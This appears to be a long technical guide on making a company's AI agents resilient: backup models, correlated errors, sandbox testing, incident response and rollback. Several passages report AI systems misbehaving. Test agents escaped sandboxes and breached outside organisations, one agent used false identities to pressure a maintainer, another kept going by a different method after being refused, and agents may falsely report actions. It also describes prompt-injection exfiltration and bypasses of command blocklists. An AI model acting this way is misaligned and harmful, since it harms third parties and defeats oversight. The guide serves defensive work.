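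β, the share of outages that affect both suppliers, is hard to estimate. If a company has recorded 20 outages and two of them affected both suppliers, the obvious estimate is 10 per cent. With so few outages, the true figure could plausibly lie between 1 and 32 per cent, which means about 40 minutes to 14 hours of joint downtime a year.

The formula also assumes that switching is instantaneous. If the first supplier has 20 outages a year, the second supplier is also down for two of them, and switching takes ten minutes in each of the other 18, the company loses another three hours a year. Faster switching may therefore help almost as much as a more independent supplier.

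Figures like 0.5 per cent are also a poor guide to withdrawals. Fable 5 was suspended for 18 days, or 432 hours, almost ten times the yearly downtime in this example. Without a backup, 180,000 invoices would have had to wait or be processed by people.

### Models that make the same mistakes

A second model can help when the first gives no answer, but switching to it won't help if both models give the same wrong answer.

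The classic evidence comes from ordinary software. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, had students at two universities independently write 27 programs from the same specification. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers then ran all 27 on one million random test cases.

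Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99 per cent of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the tests, about ten times as many as expected if they failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed. Some parts of the problem were hard, and different people got them wrong on the same inputs.

The programmers were students and the inputs were random, so the tenfold figure may not apply to other software. A second program may still be useful, because only one program was wrong on most of the tests where anything failed. But the experiment shows that having separate authors is not enough to make failures independent.

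#### What studies of language models have found

Language models have more in common than those programs did, since their makers often use similar training data and methods. The earlier figure of about 60 per cent comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. It is how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Each question had three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would agree 33 per cent of the time. On another set of 12,032 questions, the rate for 349 models was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

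Models from the same developer agreed more often than others, as did models with the same basic design. Pairs of accurate models also shared more of their wrong answers than pairs of weaker ones, even after Kim, Garg and colleagues accounted for developer and design. A company that picks the two best models on the market may therefore find that their errors overlap more than it expected.

The 60 per cent applies only to questions that both models got wrong. It doesn't mean that a second model misses 60 per cent of the first one's errors, because the second may correctly answer many of the questions that the first got wrong.

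*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even closer agreement. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. The paper attributes this gap to shared errors, but giving weak and strong models equal votes would probably lose some accuracy anyway.

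The paper also reports that at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, and concludes that the group "knows" the answer. But if each question had four options, at least one of 15 models guessing at random would be right 98.7 per cent of the time.

Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. For people, it is usually 0.1 to 0.3. With a correlation of 0.77, averaging three equally accurate forecasts with no consistent bias reduces the average squared error by only about 15 per cent, rather than the 67 per cent expected if their errors were independent. Some of the correlation probably comes from the questions, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

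#### Choosing a more independent pair

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a way to predict which models would fail together. They collected 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed the text, much like making a zip file. Answers that compress well together share patterns of wording and structure. They adjusted for how often each character appeared, then compared all 703 pairs of models on ten separate benchmarks.

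Pairs with less similar patterns shared fewer wrong answers. Agreement on wrong answers beyond chance was 0.167 in the most similar group of pairs and 48 per cent lower, at 0.086, in the least similar group. The relationship held on all ten benchmarks after adjustments for accuracy and similarity of meaning. But it was weak, with an average correlation of −0.216, so a company can't rely on it to pick the best pair for its own use. Tieman and Markou tested the models without tools or memory, both of which could change how an agent fails.

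The invoice company can use its own test set to measure more directly how often both models get the same invoice wrong. Suppose each model gets 50 of the 1,000 invoices wrong. If the errors were independent, the company would expect both models to fail on the same two or three invoices. If they both fail on 20, switching would fix 30 errors, introduce 30 new ones and leave the other 20. The company should look closely at those 20, because they show where it needs an ordinary program or a person.

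### EU rules on switching and exit

Two EU laws help some companies change suppliers. One of them, the Data Act, has had rules on cloud switching in force since September 2025. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) explains that cloud customers can leave on two months' notice and move their data and other digital assets within 30 days. Providers can take up to seven months if 30 days is technically unfeasible. From January 2027, they can't charge customers for switching.

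It is unclear whether these rules cover access to a model. The definition of a cloud service is broad, but The Next Web reported in August 2026 that nobody had ruled on the question. Even if they applied, the rules would have done little for Cursor's users, because they protect customers who choose to leave a supplier, not those whose supplier withdraws. Moving data also doesn't make a new model behave like the old one.

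The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, goes further for banks, insurers, payment firms and most other financial companies. For technology services that support critical or important functions, these companies need a documented and tested exit plan that includes alternatives and a way to move the work. They must also consider whether they depend too heavily on one supplier. Their contracts must require the supplier to keep providing the service for a transition period while the customer moves. A transition period would help if a supplier ended a contract, but it could not have kept Fable 5 available, because Anthropic had to obey the government's order.

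DORA does not apply to the invoice company because it only pays its own bills. The company can still ask for a transition period in its contracts, including after a change of ownership. Six months would match OpenAI's usual notice for retiring a model and would leave enough time to test a replacement and run a full rehearsal.

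## Testing the isolation and recovering when it fails

A rehearsal shows whether a backup model works before the company needs it. Sandboxes need similar tests, because an agent that never tries to leave its sandbox will work normally even if the sandbox is missing. Anthropic has put more engineering effort into containment than into any other way of limiting the damage its agents can do, and it reports that many of its most surprising security failures involved containment.

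### Trying each forbidden action

The invoice company can test a boundary in five steps:

1. List what each agent must not be able to do, using the access map and the payment rules.
2. Run a script inside the agent's sandbox, under the agent's identity, that attempts everything on the list.
3. Have the script attempt the permitted actions too.
4. Compare the results with logs outside the sandbox, which the agent cannot alter.
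5. Repeat the test after every change to the sandbox, the rules, the server or the agent.

A fixed script is better than the agent for step 2, because the agent may decline to attempt something forbidden, or wrongly report that it tried, and neither result shows whether the sandbox works. Step 3 guards against mistaking a network failure for a working sandbox, since every forbidden connection also fails when the network cable is unplugged.

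Logs from outside the sandbox matter because an error message inside it can be caused by something other than the boundary, such as a mistyped address. For the network test, the company could set up a harmless internet server that responds to any request. If the gateway recorded a refusal and the server received nothing, the boundary held.

The UK AI Security Institute classifies the isolation of its test environments by the tools a model can use and the model's access to the host machine and the network. The table applies these three categories to the payment agent and adds credentials and business actions.

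| Area | Attempt from inside the sandbox | Result if the boundary holds |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Search the mailbox | The gateway refuses |
| Host | Read another agent's files, or change the payment agent's own settings | The operating system refuses |
| Network | Contact the test server, then the staff files | The gateway refuses, and nothing reaches either |
| Credentials | Use the payment token on the supplier records | The supplier records reject the token |
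| Actions | Pay $5,001, pay an invoice twice, or change a supplier's account | The payment system refuses |

For the last row, the company should use a dummy supplier with a bank account that the company owns, so that it gets the money back if a payment goes through.

The company's map has 15 agent-system pairs and six message routes, which makes 21 checks, not counting the payment rules. A script can run them all in a few minutes.

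Passing an isolation test shows only that the attempts in the test fail. Rashidi describes ShellSieve, a program that looked for ways around 1,709 lists of banned commands from GitHub projects. It found 69.0 to 98.6 per cent of the lists fragile, depending on the kind of bypass. A test that tried only the banned commands would have missed these weaknesses. The company should therefore check outcomes, such as whether a protected file has changed, and try several ways of causing each one.

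People can also look for gaps that nobody listed. In their October 2026 practices, NIST and its partner agencies recommend that both humans and AI systems attack the controls before anyone relies on them. The Vanguard USA quotes their warning to use AI systems for this only where actions outside the test's scope could not harm critical systems.

The full test can wait until something changes, but a short test should run whenever a sandbox starts. If the short test takes 0.2 seconds to confirm that the sandbox can't reach a forbidden file or a forbidden address, it adds a total of about 33 minutes of waiting across 10,000 scripts a day. If the test fails, the script shouldn't run.

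### GitLab's sandbox

GitLab, a platform for storing and building software, made the opposite choice its default. Companies can have agents carry out jobs there, which GitLab calls flows, on machines called runners. A program called Anthropic Sandbox Runtime confines each flow. GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* lists three conditions for the sandbox to start:

- The container image, the package of files from which the job's container starts, includes the runtime.
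- The session takes place on a runner.
- The job has permission to create the private view of the machine that the runtime needs.

If any of these conditions fails, the flow still runs but is, in GitLab's word, "unprotected." It can contact any address that its runner can contact, and the company's network rules have no effect. Someone has to read the job log to see the warning.

When a sandbox cannot start, GitLab runs the job without it so that work can continue. Engineers call this failing open. Customers may well prefer it for harmless jobs, but it means that a job that processes strangers' text runs without the protection it needs.

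GitLab 19.6 added a setting that stops the job instead, which engineers call failing closed. The sandbox had been generally available since version 18.8. An administrator can require it for a whole installation, and the owner of a top-level group can require it for every project in the group. Individual projects can't turn the requirement off.

The setting only checks whether the job contains a command with the runtime's name, and a project that uses its own image or set-up script can give that name to any program. GitLab therefore does not guarantee isolation for those projects. It recommends a firewall or similar network rule where the jobs run, which limits a job's connections even if its sandbox is missing.

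#### What a test of GitLab's sandbox should cover

When the sandbox does start, it allows connections to four destinations by default, including the customer's GitLab site. Customers can add a long list of recommended addresses for software packages and development tools. GitLab keeps this list off by default and warns that an agent could send data out through it. The list includes general storage addresses on Amazon's cloud, where anyone can rent space. InfoQ (2026) points out that an attacker can use approved services too, and that an agent can look for an unintended route through them.

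A customer could run these tests:

1. Start a flow with the sandbox and try a forbidden address, a write outside the permitted folders and a read of the folder that holds login keys. All three should fail.
2. Turn on the new requirement and start a flow from an image without the runtime. The job should stop.
3. Turn off the administrator setting that lets projects extend the allowlist, then add an address in a project's configuration file. GitLab should ignore the addition.
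4. Run a job without the sandbox and try the forbidden address again. The firewall should block it.

GitLab suggests testing the isolation by running a flow that prints the results. The customer should compare this output with the firewall's records, because the output comes from inside the environment being tested.

The sandbox also doesn't cover the job's set-up script, which runs before the sandbox starts, with the access tokens of whoever triggered the flow. GitLab warns that anyone who can change the configuration file can therefore influence what runs in a colleague's environment. Its Japanese guide advises customers to keep the script short and have a security reviewer approve changes to the file.

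GitLab's development shows why old tests need updating. Flows could once write only to their working folder and to one GitLab folder inside the shared temporary folder. Agents tended to use the rest of the temporary folder too, so the limit led to awkward workarounds. GitLab's *Allow /tmp writes in the SRT sandbox for Duo Workflow* made the whole temporary folder writable and moved the sandbox's settings to a protected folder. GitLab's documentation now gives another location for those settings, so a test that used the first protected location would check the wrong file.

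### A score for each layer

Buyers rarely get to test every product before choosing one. *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, by the developer georgebuilds, offers a way to compare products without testing them. This is the system that gave E2B a high score for isolation and a poor one for secrets. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* explains the taxonomy's seven layers: isolation of the running code, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control of actions, and records of what happened. Each layer gets a score from 0 to 4 for strength and another from 0 to 3 for how finely a customer can adjust it.

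| Strength | Meaning | Example from the invoice company |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing enforces the rule | An agent can contact any address |
| 1 | The confined program can ignore the rule | A setting points to the gateway, but direct connections also work |
| 2 | Outside software enforces the rule, but an operator can change it | The gateway provides the only connection |
| 3 | The kernel enforces the rule and cannot lift it afterwards | Landlock blocks a folder |
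| 4 | The protected thing does not exist inside the sandbox | A script's microVM has no network connection |

The taxonomy also has rules for particular threats, such as counting a system as protected against data theft only if files, network and credentials each score at least 2. A strong virtual machine with an open network and readable passwords fails this test, and georgebuilds calls that combination the most common set-up. No product covers all seven layers well, so the advice is to combine products and take the highest score in each layer.

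Combining the highest scores from different products needs care, because the scores may apply to different parts of the system. Suppose one product blocks network access for an agent's scripts and another protects passwords in the agent's main program. Together they score well for network and credential protection, but the main program may still have open network access.

The evidence for the scores is also thin. georgebuilds has scored 26 products, nearly all from their documentation rather than hands-on tests. The project states which scores are unverified and includes a program that customers can run in a sandbox to check the claims. GitLab's case shows how far practice can differ from documentation. Its network rules might earn a 2 based on the documentation, but a job whose sandbox failed to start deserves a 0.

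In TechRadar, the head of Coder, a company that sells development environments, says the taxonomy has no layer for what happens after containment fails, such as automatic shutdown or replacement of credentials. He also says it scores whether a product keeps good records, but not how quickly a person learns of an unusual event. A product could therefore score well on records while its owners took days to notice a break-in.

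### What failed in the summer of 2026

In July 2026, the network boundary failed while OpenAI was testing two versions of its GPT-5.6 Sol model on a set of hacking problems. According to TechRadar, the test environment's only permitted exit was a proxy that passed on approved requests, and the proxy had a flaw nobody knew about. The models also obtained credentials that worked on the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and got into those systems.

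METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, counted about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents, of which about 700 joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, 2026). TechRadar describes the models as trying to get the answers to their own test, whereas METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scoring worked.

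Hugging Face detected the intrusion independently. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. Both companies had relevant records, but nobody combined them quickly.

Anthropic's case had a simpler cause. TechRadar's *Why are so many AI models going 'rogue'?* reports that several Claude models were taking part in a hacking exercise in a sandbox that somebody had left connected to the internet. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the models got into the systems of three real organisations, and that harmful software from one model ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July, at least three months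 after the earliest tests in April.

Meta then reported that one of its models had attacked another company's infrastructure during a test. Again, the sandbox had internet access by mistake. In both the Anthropic and Meta cases, a single attempt to contact an outside server beforehand should have revealed the open connection. This check would probably have missed the flaw in OpenAI's proxy, because the proxy would have refused an ordinary forbidden request.

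#### One contractor in three cases

An outside contractor, Irregular, ran the tests for both Anthropic and Meta. TechRadar's *Have we crossed the AI Rubicon?* counts four escapes that summer and traces three of them to Irregular, with the same kind of mistake each time. The third Irregular case involved Google.

Irregular may account for three out of four simply because it runs a large share of such tests. A fair comparison with other contractors would require knowing how many tests each of them ran. The timing of the reports doesn't help either, because the article's author, an executive at the IT company Advania UK, suspects that one disclosure pushed other laboratories to make theirs.

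Still, the cases look like the kind of common-cause failure that the beta-factor model is meant to measure, since one contractor's habits affected safety at several competing laboratories. The invoice company could create the same problem on a smaller scale if it hired one firm to build both its main system and its backup. It should at least have someone else test them.

#### How much this resembles ordinary company use

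These tests were unusual because laboratories removed safeguards that customers' models normally have, in order to measure the most that their models could do. The models were also working on hacking problems, which involve searching for weaknesses, and an agent that compares invoices has much less reason to do that.

In July, the UK AI Security Institute found unauthorised real-world activity in 10 of 122 test runs, or 8 per cent. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used false identities to pressure the person in charge, who refused. Investigators found no resulting harm. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* warns against treating the 8 per cent as a failure rate for commercial products, because the institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards.

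A weaker source gives a much lower rate. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, which summarises an article sponsored by the security company BeyondTrust, reports that an unnamed laboratory disclosed six incidents in 141,006 evaluations, or about one in 23,500. The two rates differ so much because the tests and the definitions of an incident differ, and neither can be used to predict how often a company's own agents will misbehave.

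Smaller oversteps are probably more relevant to a company. Rashidi cites a measurement in which agents given realistic requests took harmless but out-of-scope actions, such as changing a file the user had not mentioned, at rates of up to 17.1 per cent. The Replit deletion and the gym booking also involved agents doing ordinary work.

The configuration mistakes carry over even more directly. An accounts department can accidentally leave a sandbox connected to the internet as easily as a laboratory can. The invoice company's agents are less likely to exploit the connection on their own, but an attacker who controls one of them would.

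### Ten practices for incidents

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that companies using agents can apply them too. In outline, the agencies recommend that organisations:

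1. Limit each agent to the access it needs, use environments only once, route network traffic through a monitored gateway, and assume that agents will find any misconfiguration.
2. Prepare people with drills, a severity scale, a channel for reports from outsiders, and independent auditors. Senior leaders should accept the risk before work starts.
3. Monitor the model, the software around it, the machine and the network. Canaries, which are decoys that no legitimate task touches, can reveal an agent outside its limits.
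4. Test the monitors and protect them from the agents, whose output may contain an attack on the monitor.
5. Preserve the evidence, including actions that the system refused. People should verify the main facts and cross-check them with a model from another family.
6. Shut down the affected agents, pause similar ones, cancel any credentials they accessed, and rebuild damaged environments.
7. Confirm that containment works before restarting, for example by replaying the incident against the new controls.
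8. Notify everyone whose systems the agents compromised or exploited, and share timelines and transcripts with them.
9. Make any reports the law requires, and then voluntarily share the AI-specific details with the government.
10. Tell the public what happened, where appropriate.

Some of this, such as keeping copies of a model at different stages of training, is mainly for laboratories. Most of the rest would suit the invoice company with little change.

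The agencies also define a near-miss, an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not. If the payment agent attempts a $6,000 payment on its own initiative and the payment system refuses it, the company should probably investigate the attempt as a near-miss. Eurasia Review recommends that organisations record near-misses in a common format that covers the task, boundary, evidence, containment and effects. Otherwise, a company that refuses a bad payment may never learn that others have seen the same behaviour.

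#### Causes and victims

The agencies' definition of a control incident covers only uninstructed actions, so it excludes an agent that follows a planted instruction. According to Lebanon24, the BeyondTrust article objects that when an incident begins, investigators know which identity the agent used, what permissions it had and what it did, but usually not why it acted. The objection is fair, at least for the first hour, so the invoice company should stop a suspicious payment agent the same way whatever the cause and classify the incident later.

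Another criticism, made by Parnes (2026) in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, is that the guidance leaves third-party victims dangerously exposed. Parnes works for Mitiga, which sells incident-response services. The eighth practice asks organisations to notify victims, including those whose systems were used only to reach another target. But the practice is voluntary, so it gives victims no right to be told, and it helps only after the agent's operator has realised what happened. Hugging Face, for example, found the intrusion before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible.

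To prepare for that position, a company should know whom to contact at each of its AI suppliers, and its contracts can require prompt notice if a supplier's agents reach its systems. It may also need a model to help read the evidence. Hugging Face reportedly used a Chinese open model for this because commercial models refused to process real attack material. The invoice company could choose a suitable model in advance and test it on an old log.

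#### The first hour

More than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on AI incidents in May 2026. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports two of the difficulties they discussed. An agent can use many connected services, so isolating one machine may not stop it. Models can also give different answers under similar conditions, which makes an incident hard to reproduce.

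For the payment agent, a sensible order would be:

1. Block the agent at the gateway and cancel its tokens.
2. Hold every payment that has not left the bank.
3. Pause the other two agents and check whether they did anything similar.
4. Copy the logs, the agent's memory and the disk of its sandbox.
5. Tell the bank and anyone whose data or systems the agent reached.

The first step is to block the agent, which stops further requests through every service behind the gateway even if the agent is still running somewhere. Staff should be able to do this at night without waiting for a manager, because blocking the agent by mistake only delays some payments.

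Step 4 conflicts with the earlier advice to delete each script's microVM after use, because deletion destroys evidence. The company could move each used disk to storage that no agent can reach and delete it after a week. If a script changes 5 MB on average, 10,000 runs a day produce 50 GB, so a week's evidence takes an affordable 350 GB. The disks contain invoices and ledger lines, so they need the same protection as the originals.

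MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to adapt its general incident guidance to AI. One part would cover cybersecurity incidents, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

### Undoing an agent's changes

After stopping an agent, the company has to repair what the agent changed. One way to do this is rollback, which means restoring a snapshot, or saved copy, of the system's state. Some commercial sandboxes already support snapshots. OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents*, for example, lists them among the capabilities of its sandboxes, which are still in beta.

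Copying everything takes time, so a more efficient system saves only what has changed since the last copy. Rashidi reports that DeltaBox does this and can save or restore a state in less than ten milliseconds. At that speed, the invoice company could save a copy before each of its 10,000 daily scripts and add less than two minutes of delay a day.

A transaction goes further by treating several changes as one unit:

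1. The system records the starting state.
2. The agent works on a provisional copy.
3. A program checks the result.
4. If the result passes, all the changes take effect together. Otherwise, the system discards them all.

Rolling back a failed job prevents partial changes, such as a ledger that shows a discount on an invoice but not the matching change to the amount owed. Rashidi describes a transactional sandbox that intercepted every high-risk command in its developers' tests and rolled back successfully every time.

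As with the backup model's test, a perfect result means little without the number of trials. Even 20 successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 14 per cent. The interception result also depends on which commands the developers counted as high-risk, and the many fragile lists that ShellSieve found suggest that such commands are hard to choose correctly.

Making changes provisional can also reduce how often people have to approve an agent's actions. Rashidi cites YoloFS, whose developers reviewed 290 public reports of misuse across 13 agent frameworks. They found that people usually had to choose between giving an agent free use of their files and constantly approving its actions. With YoloFS, the agent's changes are provisional, so people can see the effects and correct them.

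#### When rollback makes things worse

The invoice company already discards its script sandboxes, so rollback matters more for its ledger, supplier records and agent memory. Restoring the ledger is risky because other people and programs use it. With hourly snapshots, a rollback could erase the records of more than 400 payments, worth about $42,000 in total. The money would already have left the bank, but the ledger would show the invoices as unpaid.

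The agents might then try to pay them again. The payment system's rule against paying an invoice twice would stop this, unless someone had also rolled back its records. It would be safer to leave the ledger in place and add entries that correct the agent's mistakes, as accountants do with human errors.

A snapshot may contain the cause of the problem. If an attacker planted an instruction in the agent's memory on Monday and the company noticed on Thursday, restoring Wednesday's snapshot would bring the instruction back. The agencies recommend rebuilding from versions that someone has verified. The company should therefore keep several older snapshots and run the boundary tests again after a restore, because an old snapshot may bring back an old access rule.

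#### What rollback cannot reach

Rollback works only on systems the company controls. It cannot undo:

- a payment that has left the bank, although the recipient may return it
- data that someone outside has seen or copied
- an email that someone has acted on
- a change to another organisation's system, such as the lost place on the gym's waiting list
- software that other people have already installed
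- whatever a thief did with a stolen credential before its owner cancelled it.

Thieves can run up large charges quickly with stolen credentials. Lebanon24 reports that OpenCode, which makes a coding agent, told 1.4 per cent of its hosted service's users that their keys to outside AI suppliers had been exposed. Some users reported unauthorised charges of up to $1,700 in one night. OpenCode could delete its own copies of the keys, but only the account holders could cancel them with the suppliers that issued them.

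A transaction can include an outside action only by delaying it. The one-day hold on payments suggested earlier does this, but it keeps about $1 million waiting at any time. A delay also works for email and for files that go to customers, as long as someone or something checks them before they leave.

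## Deciding how much isolation a task needs

A tighter sandbox limits the damage a failure can do, but it also makes ordinary work slower and more awkward. The invoice company faces a similar trade-off when it holds payments for a day, which gives it time to catch a mistake but makes its suppliers wait longer for their money. Huang and Zhou recommend the tightest sandbox that still lets an agent do its task. That rules out sandboxes that break the work, but it doesn't settle how much time or money a tighter one is worth, which depends on the task, even within one company.

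### What isolation costs

The delay and extra computing a sandbox adds are its easiest drawbacks to measure, and both are small for the invoice company. Other drawbacks appear only once people use the sandbox.

Somebody has to keep a sandbox's rules up to date. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring. A permission set in advance may also not fit a later situation, according to a review of 21 proposed designs and five commercial agents cited in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026).

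A sandbox can also make legitimate tasks fail. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Haugland et al., 2026), from Cursor, explains that ordinary commands for building and testing software often need unexpected privileges. In Cursor's internal tests, agents kept retrying the same blocked command, but they recovered much better once the error message named the restriction. In May 2026, users on Cursor's forum were still reporting sandboxes that broke network name lookups, command shells and file searches, though these reports don't establish how common such failures are.

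Stronger isolation can also make debugging and monitoring harder. Anthropic first ran all of Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, inside a virtual machine. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that any failure while the virtual machine was starting made the product unusable, and the agent could not help find the fault. Anthropic then moved the agent out of the virtual machine and left only the code that the agent runs inside it. Customers' security software also could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine, so administrators had to rely on logs retrieved afterwards. A stronger boundary may therefore limit the damage from a break-in but delay its discovery.

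### What isolation saves

In return, the company can work out the most it could lose. Brooker (2026) gives the example of an agent that handles refunds. If a program outside the agent allows only one refund per order, and never more than the purchase price, the company can calculate the largest possible total without predicting every prompt injection. The invoice company's cap of $1.2 million in any 24 hours works the same way. The calculation holds only if the agent cannot bypass the program.

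Isolation also reduces how often people have to approve an agent's actions, because the agent can work freely inside the sandbox and ask only when it needs something outside. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84 per cent in the company's own use of Claude Code, its coding agent. Haugland reports that sandboxed agents in Cursor stopped 40 per cent less often than unsandboxed ones.

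Both figures are self-reported, and neither company gives details of the comparison. One measures permission prompts and the other measures interruptions, so they don't show that Anthropic's sandbox works twice as well.

### Approval fatigue

Many people don't read each approval prompt carefully, especially after a long series of them, which security engineers call approval fatigue. Cutting prompts therefore gives up less protection than it would if people read each one carefully.

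Anthropic's earlier posts reported that users approved about 93 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97 per cent. A high approval rate is by itself weak evidence that users approve carelessly, because most prompts probably concern safe commands that a careful reader would also approve. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude presented, but people can reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach.

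Anthropic also reports a more informative experiment, in which a research company had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated check, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

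These results are also self-reported, and Anthropic used them to justify making auto mode the default. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so developers may be more careful. But this doesn't easily explain the decline within a session, because the testers had nothing to lose at the start either.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), the paper that presents YoloFS, found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of its 290 reports of misuse. In 80 of them, users had set the agent to approve everything automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files, and a few reports involved both problems. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how often reviews prevented harm.

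Requiring more approvals can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that requires a person's approval five times with one that requires it hundreds of times. By the 300th request, the second system's reviewer is tired and likely to approve a dangerous action that the first system's reviewer would have caught.

Refusing a request may not stop an agent. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one interviewee had refused several requests, but the agent continued by another method. The interviewee could not tell whether it was still staying within the limit. A sandbox restricts every method that passes through it, even when nobody is watching.

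An automated check doesn't get tired, but it makes mistakes. In an earlier test, auto mode missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) proposes, as a hypothesis for future research, that reviewers would look more closely if a request previewed the action's effects. For the invoice company, such a request might read "Pay Harlow Paper $6,000; the ledger shows $600" instead of displaying the agent's command.

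### How many people use a sandbox

Prasakis ran an informal online survey before building SideKernel. Of the 80 people who replied, 68 used coding agents:

| Use of a sandbox for coding agents | People | Share of the 68 |
|---|---|---|
| Use one now | 26 | 38.2% |
| Used one but stopped | 7 | 10.3% |
| Have never used one | 35 | 51.5% |

Prasakis found these people through a professional network, a startup community in Zurich and online groups at Georgia Tech. A third of the agent users worked in cybersecurity, so the true rate of use is probably much lower. Even with a random sample of 68 people, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 28 to 50 per cent.

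However, seven of the 35 people who had "never used" a sandbox said the one built into their coding agent was sufficient, so some may have been using a sandbox without counting it.

Twenty-one of the 35 had never considered sandboxing, 11 knew of no good options, and only four had looked into it and found it too difficult. But six of the seven people who had stopped using sandboxing said the security benefit was not worth the effort. Current and former users complained most about networking, having to set up their tools again, and sharing files with the sandbox, and a few mentioned slowness or crashes.

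Many agents also seem to run without a sandbox, judging by developers' figures. In February 2026, Haugland reported that a third of requests on supported platforms ran in Cursor's sandbox. In August, Anthropic reported that 25 per cent of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission prompts switched off. That may be reckless unless the agent runs in a container, but Anthropic doesn't say how many of those sessions had other protection.

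A company can deal with the most common reason in the survey by switching a sandbox on for everyone, but people will leave it on only if ordinary work still runs smoothly.

### Three views on where to start

#### Isolate first and write rules afterwards

Anthropic recommends containing an agent's environment before steering the model's behaviour. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* explains that the company chose a sandbox over extremely detailed allowlists. Zed, which makes a code editor, sandboxes its agent's terminal and web-fetching tools by default because it doesn't trust agents to judge what a user would want.

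In a February 2026 exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt. In 25 repeat runs, Claude sent cloud credentials to an outside address 24 times. Defences that compare an agent's actions with the user's wishes had no mismatch to detect, because the user had given the instruction. Limits on file and network access would have stopped the leak.

But another of Anthropic's cases shows why the rules can't be put off for long. Claude Cowork's sandbox allowed connections to Anthropic's own service, which the product needs. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could make the agent upload a user's files to somebody else's account on that service, even though the sandbox was working as designed. Anthropic had to add a rule about which account the agent could use.

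#### Control access to the tools

Octopus Deploy, which sells software for releasing and running applications, argues that sandboxes matter much less for shared business agents than for agents on developers' computers. An agent on a developer's computer needs a sandbox because it may have access to files, commands and personal credentials. In a shared agent, the model only turns text into more text, and the agent does a specific job through a few tools. These tools are usually ordinary web services, and companies already know how to control access to those.

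Octopus has a commercial interest in this argument because shared agents fit its products well. The argument is still good when an agent has a fixed set of tools. In the Replit and gym-booking cases, better access control would have prevented the damage, but a stronger sandbox would not have. The argument is much weaker when an agent writes and runs new code, and Octopus accepts that untrusted scripts may need a sandbox.

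#### Keep agents away from sensitive work

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners would limit agents to low-risk tasks for now. Tag1, a consultancy, takes a similar view of email. It says no email program lets a user limit an agent to a single folder, or to writing drafts without sending them. Until one does, Tag1 considers it safer not to give agents any access to an inbox.

This approach prevents even the failures that get past a sandbox and access rules, because the agent never has the sensitive access. But somebody still has to do the work. If a person needs one minute to check an invoice, 10,000 invoices a day require about 167 hours of work, enough for roughly 21 full-time employees. The invoice company can address much of Tag1's objection by creating a separate mailbox that receives only invoices, so the agent never has access to private mail.

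### Is a microVM worth the money?

Suppose the company is deciding whether to move its invoice-checking scripts from containers to microVMs. The expected loss it avoids in a year is:

loss avoided = p × r × L

Here, *p* is the chance that a script escapes its container during the year, *r* is the share of escapes that a microVM would prevent, and *L* is the average loss from an escape. Assume that *r* is 0.9 and *L* is $500,000, including wrongful payments, the investigation and the disclosure of supplier records.

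If the company's server supports microVMs, the main cost is upkeep. Ten hours a month at $100 an hour comes to $12,000 a year. If the company has to rent a physical machine at $100 a day, the total rises to $48,500.

Nobody has a reliable figure for *p*. The table starts from an estimate of 3 per cent and allows for the true value being up to ten times higher or lower.

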